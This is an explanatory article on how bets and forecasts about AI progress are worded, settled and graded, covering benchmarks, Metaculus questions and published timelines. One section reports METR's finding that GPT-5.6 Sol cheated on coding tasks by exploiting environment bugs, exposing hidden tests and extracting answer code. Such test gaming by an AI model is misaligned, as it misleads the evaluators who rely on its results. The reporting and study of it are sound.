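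Grilo's median forecast for unemployment in 2027 was about 4%, while Manheim's was above 6%. Manheim said he expected higher unemployment only "in part" because of AI. He also thought US economic policy was making a recession more likely, so he could win the bet even if AI caused no job losses. He considered the odds close to fair and bet mainly to put his pessimism on record.

Manheim first suggested betting on unemployment above 8% at any time before the end of 2027. The bet instead uses the average over calendar year 2027, which is a harder condition to meet. If unemployment rose steadily from 5% in January to 10.5% in December, the average would be 7.75% and Manheim would lose, even though the rate would have been above 8% since August.

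The bet that prompted this exchange concerned an AI market crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt Ellen put up $5,000 against $25,000 from an experienced trader called Marcus, who is not Gary Marcus. They agreed to call it a crash if at least two of three conditions were met:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
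- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Ellen expected investors to lose patience with AI companies that were spending too much on data centres. He thought a crash was likely by 2029, mostly in investment, and that subscription income might largely hold up. A commenter asked how that scenario fitted the bet's terms, which required revenues to fall by at least half. The scenario mostly doesn't fit them, and Ellen conceded that the revenue conditions were an indirect way to express his view.

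He had proposed measures of investment, such as a fall in venture capital deals. Marcus wanted to exclude declines caused by interest rates, tariffs or the broader market. A large funding round for an unrelated company such as SpaceX could also distort the venture capital total. Ellen worried that Anthropic's executives would resist selling shares at a lower price for as long as they could, as homeowners do in a downturn, so its valuation might not fall in time. The two men settled on revenue because it was easier to verify. Ellen accepted that it fit his theory less well, partly in exchange for long odds.

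He first estimated his chance of winning at about 25%, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. He later lowered the estimate to about one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but said he would stick to the bet. Marcus put Ellen's chance at about 4%, mostly from accidents such as fraud or internal turmoil at one of the companies.

Marcus has almost certainly won. OpenAI's revenue was running at over $20 billion a year in 2025, according to Sherwood News, so a single month at that rate brought in more than the $1.6 billion that the terms set for a whole year. For Ellen to win, both of the other conditions would therefore have to be met. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's data centre business had earned $89 billion in its latest quarter, and that figure would have to fall by 90% before the year ends. Ellen could still be right about a crash by 2029, since investors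 could abandon AI companies in 2027, three months after he has paid.

### Re-running a bet over other years

The best-known bet on economic statistics shows how much the choice of years can affect the result. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich expected a growing population to make them scarce. He and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more after ten years, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

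Many people thought Simon's win over Ehrlich confirmed his view that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity. *Luck or Skill?* (2010), by Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski, re-ran the wager over other ten-year periods since 1900. Ehrlich would have won more than half of them, so Simon owed much of his win to the decade he happened to bet on. The results don't vindicate Ehrlich's theory, though, since a war or a building boom can raise the price of copper as easily as population growth can.

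Before they sign, people designing a bet on AI can check how often past years would have met its condition without AI. If the answer is often, the result will depend heavily on the period they choose. Karnofsky considered this and believes his side would have lost over every previous 20-year period in human history. Manheim's condition looks worse by this test, because US unemployment averaged more than 8% in every year from 2009 to 2012, after the financial crisis.

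The growth bet does much better. Since the official quarterly figures began in 1947, output per person has never been 15% above the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier. But real GDP grew by 18.9% in 1942, when the United States was mobilizing for war, so MacAskill has at least one way to win that has nothing to do with AI.

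## How benchmark rules and question wording change the result

Wars and recessions can decide a bet on economic statistics, which is a good reason to bet on benchmark scores instead, though a score depends on how testers run the benchmark as well as on the AI. In 2026, testers published scores for the same AI model that differed enough to reverse the outcome of a bet, and found serious errors in tests that people had relied on for months.

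### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI has to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and scores an AI by comparing the number of actions it needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave OpenAI's newest model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day in September 2026.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed the history when it got long.

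OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why memory matters so much. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to work out the game again on every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

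Memory made more difference to Astra than reasoning effort did. It scored 96.7% in the adapter with effort set to "none", and 62.7% in the Standard harness with effort at the maximum. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000.

Suppose two people had bet on whether "an AI model will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026". The person who bet yes would

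cite ARC Prize's figure of 99.9%, and the person who bet no would cite its figure of 62.7%. Both would be quoting ARC Prize correctly.

Which harness to use depends on what the bet is about. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI recommends the settings used in its own products. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is sound for a bet on what AI can do, because people will use the model with its memory switched on. A bet on how fast AI is improving needs the same harness throughout.

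News reports are a poor way to settle such a bet. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score was 13 times Sol's in that comparison, but 8 times when both models used the same harness. A bet on a tenfold improvement "as reported by a major news outlet" would have paid the side betting on fast progress because of a journalist's mistake.

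### When the model cheats

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) published three estimates from these tests.

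| How METR counts runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

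A cheating run doesn't show whether Sol could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Leaving it out avoids both errors, but METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. As a result, the interval for the middle estimate runs from 13 hours to more than a year.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Other evidence led it to think Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. But the highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can change the result as much as a year and a half of progress would.

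Suppose the bet was "METR will publish a time horizon of at least 24 hours for some model by the end of June 2026". METR's post, dated 26 June, meets the deadline. The slow side would cite the 11.3 hours given by the standard rule, and the fast side would reply that METR also published a figure of 71 hours. Adding "by METR's standard method" to the terms would settle the bet for the slow side, although 24 hours is well inside the interval around 11.3. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt could have changed all three figures.

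### Errors in the answer key

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished math problems, with the research-level ones in Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, 135 problems were corrected and 12 were removed. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

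Correcting an answer key can raise a score without any change in the AI. Suppose a model was marked right on 34 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, or 68%. If its misses included the seven problems that Epoch AI removed and four others marked wrong only because the listed answers were wrong, the same answers would now earn 38 out of 43, or 88%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, reports that all scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly the same. The correction could therefore have changed who won a bet on a fixed score, but probably not a bet on which company leads.

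The correction would change the result of a bet that "an AI will solve at least 45 Tier 4 problems by the end of 2027". That was 90% of the old set, but the new set has only 43 problems, so the side betting on fast progress would lose even if an AI solved every one. If the bettors had written "90% of Tier 4", that side would win with the same AI.

Coding tests have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software, and an AI passes one if its change to the code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. Most often, the tests demanded a detail that the description hadn't mentioned. One problem's tests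 required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description.

An AI that solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. To reach 90%, it would have to pass 32 of the faulty problems, perhaps by using memorized details that it couldn't have worked out. OpenAI first suspected this kind of memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

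OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. This is contamination, meaning the model has seen test material during training. It would change the result of a bet that "an AI will score at least 80% on SWE-bench Verified by March 2026 without having trained on its problems". The side betting on fast progress would win without the last six words, but with them it would have no model that clearly qualified. The MATH condition in the Barnett and Besiroglu bet had a similar clause.

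OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best score had reached 80.3%, so anyone who had bet that AI would score 80% on "the coding benchmark that OpenAI recommends" would have won if the phrase meant the benchmark recommended when the bet was signed. If it meant the one recommended at the deadline, there might be no benchmark to judge the bet by.

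Some faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores rather than lower them. Some tests check too little, so incomplete work passes, and human reviewers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an AI that passed only sound ones could score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% score came from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

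OpenAI's first audit couldn't provide much evidence about tests that accept bad solutions, because it covered only problems that a model often failed. Models are more likely to pass problems that have such tests.

### Six ways to write a bad question

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to writing forecasting questions, lists six common faults. The simplest is ambiguity, the use of a term with several meanings, such as "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge".

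A question can have clear terms and still be underspecified because its author forgot a possible outcome. The guide's example is a question about whether a journal article will find that AI recognizes speech better than people do. The article might find that AI does better in a few settings and worse in most others, which the question doesn't cover. The ARC-AGI-3 and METR bets have this fault because the thresholds of 90% and 24 hours are clear, but the terms don't specify which run counts.

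A spurious resolution fits the literal terms of a question but not what its writer meant. For example, a question about whether the US government will nationalize an AI lab could resolve to yes if the government took over Ford to save its car factories, because Ford had a team working on self-driving cars.

Another fault the guide describes is a "trivial pathway", where the outcome depends mostly on something other than what the question's author wanted to know. Its example is a question about when AI will beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* without hardcoded knowledge. Few researchers care about the game, so the answer depends mainly on whether anyone with enough skill and money tries. Someone who knew about research budgets could forecast it well without knowing how AI learns.

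Question writers can also choose a threshold that makes the answer depend on a few unusual cases or makes it obvious. AI might be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before it can do 100%, because of a few strange jobs such as underwater basket weaving. A question on whether yearly investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion is useless because nobody doubts the answer.

The last fault is that forecasters who want a good score have an incentive to give the lowest permitted probability that the world will end this year, whatever they believe, because nobody will score them if it does. Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky avoids the equivalent problem by paying the pessimist up front.

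### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question with about 1,800 forecasters, has several of these faults. Its grander original title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, applied the name AGI to four conditions that a typical college-educated person could meet.

| Condition | Can anyone still test it? |
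|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Only by organizing a similar test |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to interpret | Yes, but models may have trained on the public sets |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images | Yes, with old papers |
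| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Yes, if somebody bothers |

One system has to do all four tasks and be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees in the game. A company couldn't qualify by joining four specialized programs together.

The Turing test is the hardest condition to settle. Judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Metaculus' separate question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025. The AGI question requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so an organizer could still build one, but people might not agree that it was equivalent. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this condition is also the hardest for an AI to meet, because it is the only one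 with an opponent trying to make the AI fail. A judge could expose most commercial chatbots by asking for something they are trained to refuse, though the refusal would reveal more about company policy than about intelligence.

The strictness of the test matters a great deal. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, two years later than the median for weakly general AI. Far fewer people had answered the Turing test question, so the two groups of forecasters may differ. But any one forecaster's median date for meeting four conditions can't be earlier than their median date for meeting the hardest of them.

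The exam condition originally required that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can't check that limit, and a model trained on much of the internet would probably exceed it. Metaculus later dropped the requirement, which had little to do with mathematical ability.

The *Montezuma's Revenge* condition is easy to test, but a company gains little from testing it, and a model trained on guides to the game may not be learning it in the way the question's author meant. On the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no", citing the game and the "unified system" rule, so the bet depended at least as much on the question's wording as on AI progress.

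### Why the median moved

On 31 August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 19 April 2027. By June 2026 it was 23 June 2028, and in late July it reached 23 August 2028. AI models had improved in the meantime, so the forecasters seemed to be moving in the wrong direction.

The passage of time without an arrival can explain the median's whole move. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. Drawing straight lines between these dates and the median gives about a 36% chance of arrival by late July 2026. Removing that 36% and rescaling the rest gives a new median in 2029. The forecasters' actual new median was earlier, so they were, if anything, more optimistic than their year-old forecast implied.

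This calculation assumes that the event hadn't happened, but the question's terms make that uncertain. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges approve it much later, so forecasters can put some probability on past dates. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a 25th percentile of 23 September, more than a month earlier. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system would qualify, while others may not have updated an old forecast.

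By then, the median had also moved to 3 September 2027, almost a year earlier than the July median. Anyone who had taken the summer's later dates as a sign that AI was stalling would have had to reverse that conclusion within three months. Astra appeared during this period and may have been part of the reason, but the medians don't show why people changed their forecasts.

Metaculus's question on a "general AI system" sets a higher bar than the weaker question, and its median moved in the opposite direction. On 20 October 2025 the median was October 2033, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), while the weaker question's was 9 May 2027. Over the next year, the first median moved about three years earlier, to November 2030, and the weaker question's moved four months later. Good news about AI should bring both dates forward. Waiting explains part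 of the difference, because a year without the event pushes back a near median more than a distant one. The weaker question's awkward conditions may explain some of the rest, though how much can't be measured from the two medians alone.

Forecasters could separate the two by giving three probabilities instead of one. Let *a* be the chance that AI has the ability by the deadline, *h* the chance that the question resolves to yes if it does, and *m* the chance that it resolves to yes if it doesn't. The probability of a yes is then

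*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *m*.

Suppose the fast side's *a* is 70% and the slow side's is 20%. With perfect wording, a yes would favour the fast side by 3.5 to 1 and a no would favour the slow side by 2.7 to 1. If they agree that *h* is 60% and *m* is 10%, the fast side's chance of a yes falls to 45% and the slow side's stays at 20%. A yes then favours the fast side by only 2.3 to 1, and a no favours the slow side by only 1.5 to 1. The two sides disagree about AI as much as before, but the result is weaker evidence of who is right.

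### Clauses that repair a benchmark bet, and what they cost

A better version of the ARC-AGI-3 bet might read as follows:

> The fast side wins if, by 31 December 2027, ARC Prize publishes a score of at least 90% on today's Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3, in today's Standard harness, from a run costing at most $50,000. Runs in which the model broke the test's rules don't count, nor do runs by models trained on the set's games. If ARC Prize withdraws the test, the arbiter will choose the closest replacement and an equally difficult score. The arbiter is [name], or [name] if the first can't serve.

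Naming the version and harness prevents the argument over 62.7% and 99.9%, but it also commits the bettors to any faults in that version. Bettors who had insisted on FrontierMath's first version would now have to settle their bet using a test with errors in 42% of its problems. Someone also has to keep running the old version. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 problems and made major changes to its harness in February 2026, so its own scores from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable. The bettors can rarely run the test themselves, since one ARC-AGI-3 run can cost more than both their stakes.

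A budget stops a company from winning just by spending more. Epoch AI tests models on mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős and gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A model that needs $400 will fail, but it may pass a few months later after a price cut. A budget therefore delays the event and makes the bet depend on price as well as capability.

A rule against contamination needs either secret problems or new ones. Secrecy makes errors harder for outsiders to find. FrontierMath's first 300 problems were complete in February 2025, and the corrected set came out 16 months later. New problems don't have to be secret, and Epoch AI checks that solutions to its Erdős problems appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. But bettors then have to trust the cutoff dates that developers publish. The supply of usable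 problems also shrinks, because a solved problem is of little use for testing a model that may have read the solution.

The fallback clause, which says what happens if the benchmark is abandoned, can decide the bet by itself. Returning both stakes tends to favor the side that bet on slow progress, because people often abandon a benchmark when AI is close to mastering it, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Using the last published score has the same bias if AI was just short of the threshold. A replacement test lets the bet continue, but it may be no better than the old one, as SWE-bench Pro showed, and somebody has to decide which score on it is as hard to reach as the original threshold.

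That job falls to an arbiter, which restores some of the discretion that Marcus and Brundage gave their judges. Metaculus sends disputes over its AGI question to the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. A testing organization knows more about the evidence but may not be free to publish it. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, and that it could freely publish anything based only on information that is now public. But if a bet requires METR to publish a score, the company that built the model may be able to delay the payout.

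## Forecasts recorded as probabilities and graded later

Bettors need an opponent who agrees to every clause. Forecasters who mainly want to know how well they understand AI can publish probabilities for many questions and grade all of them later. They don't need anyone to disagree with them, and it doesn't matter to them what money will be worth after AGI. They still have to word the questions well, and most grade their own forecasts.

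A written forecast is also useful because people's impressions of AI change quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, argues that since 2021 the mood has swung "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". In late 2025 the public saw GPT-5 as a flop, even though it was on the existing trend. Wiblin was finishing a video on why AI experts expected AGI later than before when new coding agents reversed opinion within two months.

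### Two tasks in each of five fields

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence in mid-January. For each of five fields, she named two tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier one by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. In August she scored all ten forecasts in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). The table gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

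| Field | About 80% likely | Verdict | About 20% likely | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt | Close | Make a film of over 10 minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
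| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good text adventure lasting ten hours | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra had little trouble grading two of the easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play, and in June another Anthropic model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is close to the time a ten-year-old would take. In July several AI systems got a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, a year after every system had failed problem 6.

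Other verdicts depended more on judgement. Cotra used two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, for much of the checking, and they gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable's answer was that AI had probably organized one already without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but called the result unclear, since an agent might be able to organize a party only with more trouble and expense than it would be worth.

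The mathematics paper caused the most argument. AI agents had recently found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that AI couldn't yet explain such work well enough to write the paper alone. When she made the forecast in January, she was thinking mostly of the mathematics, so she feels that AI has beaten it "in spirit". If she had bet money on the forecast, her opponent would have pointed out that the task was to write a paper.

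Her wording of the harder game task also changed slightly. In January the task was to match a top player, but in August she described it as matching a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is a lower standard. AI agents fell well short of both standards, so the change didn't affect the grade, but two bettors would have noticed it sooner than one forecaster grading herself.

### What a pair of tasks shows

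A single task with a deadline shows only whether AI could do it in time, but two tasks of different difficulty with the same deadline can also show whether the forecaster was too optimistic or too pessimistic. If AI can't do the harder task in a field unless it can do the easier one, Cotra's figures give a 20% chance that it can do neither by the end of the year, a 60% chance that it can do only the easier one, and a 20% chance that it can do both. She was probably too optimistic about that field if it can do neither, and too pessimistic if it can do both.

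Adding the second task can change which forecaster the result favours. Suppose someone who expects faster progress than Cotra gives 95% and 50% to the same two tasks. If they had both forecast only the easier task, AI's success on it would favour the other forecaster over Cotra by 95% to 80%, or 1.2 to 1. With both tasks included, success on only the easier one favours Cotra by 60% to 45%, or 1.3 to 1. Success on both favours the other forecaster by 50% to 20%, or 2.5 to 1.

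The two tasks have to be far enough apart in difficulty for this to work. Cotra thinks her video tasks were too close, because making four coherent minutes may be most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film. If so, AI will probably do both or neither, and the second task will add little information.

The five pairs also show uneven progress that a single count, like the one in the Marcus and Brundage bet, would hide. Cotra judges that mathematics is well ahead of her forecasts, the two kinds of game task are a bit ahead, and logistics and video are roughly on track.

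Ten forecasts can provide much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a sceptic had given each of the easier tasks 40% and each of the harder ones 5%. If AI can do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year, the result will favour Cotra by about 11 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for success on a single easier task. That assumes the tasks are independent, which they aren't, so the true ratio would be lower.

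Overall, Cotra thinks AI is reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted. The number of tasks completed so far only weakly supports this. If AI was equally likely to complete an unfinished task in any week of the year, an 80% chance by the end of December means about a 62% chance by 13 August, and a 20% chance means about 13%. The Olympiad keeps its full 80% because it takes place in July. Her forecasts therefore implied that AI would have done about four of the ten tasks by mid-August, and it had done three, or four counting the mathematics paper.

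Three or four successes would be ahead of schedule if Cotra expected most of them to come late in the year, when AI would be better, but she didn't say when she expected them. Her verdict seems to rest more on how easily AI did some of the tasks, especially in mathematics. She also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI, so faster progress on this list doesn't imply equally fast progress on messier work, such as weddings.

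### Numbers with percentiles

Cotra also forecast several quantities, giving a median and the 20th and 80th percentiles for each. For the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026, her median was 24 hours and her percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. By early March she thought 24 hours was much too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains how she chose the figure and why she abandoned it.

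In January the best model had a time horizon of about 5 hours. Cotra used a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles twice a year, which gives 20 hours by December. She added a little in case the trend had sped up. She later calculated what she would have forecast by measuring the trend over different periods.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
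| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Two of these three figures are above her 80th percentile, so her range was too narrow even for what she knew at the time. Then METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once in six attempts. Cotra now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

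Cotra believes she underestimated AI, but the official result may still make her January median look too high. She forecast the longest horizon that METR reports, and she expected METR to struggle to write tasks long enough to measure it. A grader who looked only at METR's standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, would find it below even her 20th percentile.

Her revenue forecast is easier to check. Her median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be earning a combined $110 billion a year in December 2026, with percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. Wiblin said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track to pass $200 billion by then. If they do, the total will be well above her median but inside her range. Someone who had bet her at even odds that the total would exceed $110 billion would win, and the bet wouldn't show that her range had included that total.

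### One year's errors are a poor guide to the next

In December 2024, Cotra answered a survey from the forecasting group Sage on what AI would do in 2025. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath. A week after she answered, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on that benchmark from about 2% to 24%.

Cotra forecast revenue of about $17 billion a year for December 2025, far below Sage's figure of $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the survey, in which Sage gave 2024 revenue as $4.5 billion. Cotra believes she chose a growth multiple and applied it to that figure. A friend of hers found that 2024 revenue was closer to $6.4 billion, and the same multiple would have given a forecast of about $24 billion.

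In 2025, Cotra overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated AI's practical value, which she notes is the reverse of the usual complaint about people's predictions. The usual complaint had fitted earlier years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote in 2022 that he and the crowd of forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks in the Barnett and Besiroglu bet. A forecaster who tries to correct for last year's mistake may therefore overcorrect.

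One year of results also provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of Cotra's forecasts of extreme events. She gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. If that doesn't happen, the result will favour a sceptic who said 1% over her by only 1.1 to 1. She also gave a 0.5% chance to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI, and one year without such a loss is too little evidence to grade that figure.

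Some other forecasters told her in early 2026 that 10% seemed high. By March she again thought it was about right, and in August she declined to raise it just because easier milestones had come early. One commenter on the January post wanted to bet instead, and offered up to $10,000 against short timelines if the two could agree on terms.

### A scenario named after a year

The AI Futures Project has graded a story instead of a list of tasks. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might surpass people by the end of 2027, and many readers took the year in the title as a confident prediction. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median dates for AGI that two of the story's authors held when it came out, along with their earlier and later medians.

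| When | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, start of the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

So in April 2025 neither man thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. The scenario was meant to express Kokotajlo's view, and his median was 2027 when the group began writing. He moved it to 2028 two months before publication. Another author later explained that changing the dates in a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work, and that the rest of the group found 2027 plausible enough. The authors also still considered 2027 the single most likely year (their mode).

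In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought was most likely on the big questions, though it's debatable whether that meant the median or the mode. They also had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely. He thinks they gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. If a story has five such details, each with an independent 20% chance, the chance that all five come true is about 1 in 3,000, so it would be pointless to grade the scenario by whether it happened as written.

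A critic in a forum discussion thought that authors whose median forecasts were 2028 and 2031 should have set the story in 2029 or 2030. The critic found choosing the most likely year "a bit disingenuous" and feared that once 2027 had passed, many people would dismiss the authors as tech enthusiasts who are always wrong. The author who had explained the choice replied that using the most likely year was fine if it lay between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers were open about it. Another commenter argued that it is prudent to warn people of a serious risk that could come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%.

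The reply answers the charge of dishonesty well, because the authors stated their uncertainty several times in the scenario. It doesn't answer the critic's other worry, since far more people see a title than read the notes beneath it. When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction. According to the project, the newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, and some credited him with results that came from Lifland's settings.

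If we count a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the project does, the gap between the scenario's 2027 and Kokotajlo's January 2026 median is about three and a half years, but his median had actually moved by about two and a half years in nine months. That is still a real change of mind, because nine months without AGI would alone have moved it much less. He said in November 2025 that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland's median moved later partly because the group had corrected errors in its model.

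The revisions have gone in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its authors' dates had become slightly earlier again and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

### How wide a short timeline is

Kokotajlo is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, yet he spreads his probability over decades. The philosopher Toby Ord has examined Kokotajlo's forecast, from early 2026, of when AI will match the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, his 10th percentile is 2027, and his 90th percentile is after 2050.

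Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential terms. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that such AI will arrive during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood these figures would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He concedes that the distribution is more informative than that, but thinks this conclusion is a better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five years.

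A wide probability distribution can still imply a strong claim about the next few years, so summarizing it as "no idea" leaves out a lot. Kokotajlo gives a 63% chance that AI will match the best experts by January 2033, a figure that many economists and some of his own colleagues would reject. Lifland's median is two years later than that.

The forecast is hard to refute quickly. Kokotajlo gave a 73% chance that 2028 would end without such AI, so that outcome would favor even a forecaster who had been certain of it by only 1.4 to 1. If it happens, people who remember only the scenario's title will probably think the evidence against him is overwhelming.

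### Grading the pace

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for the end of 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

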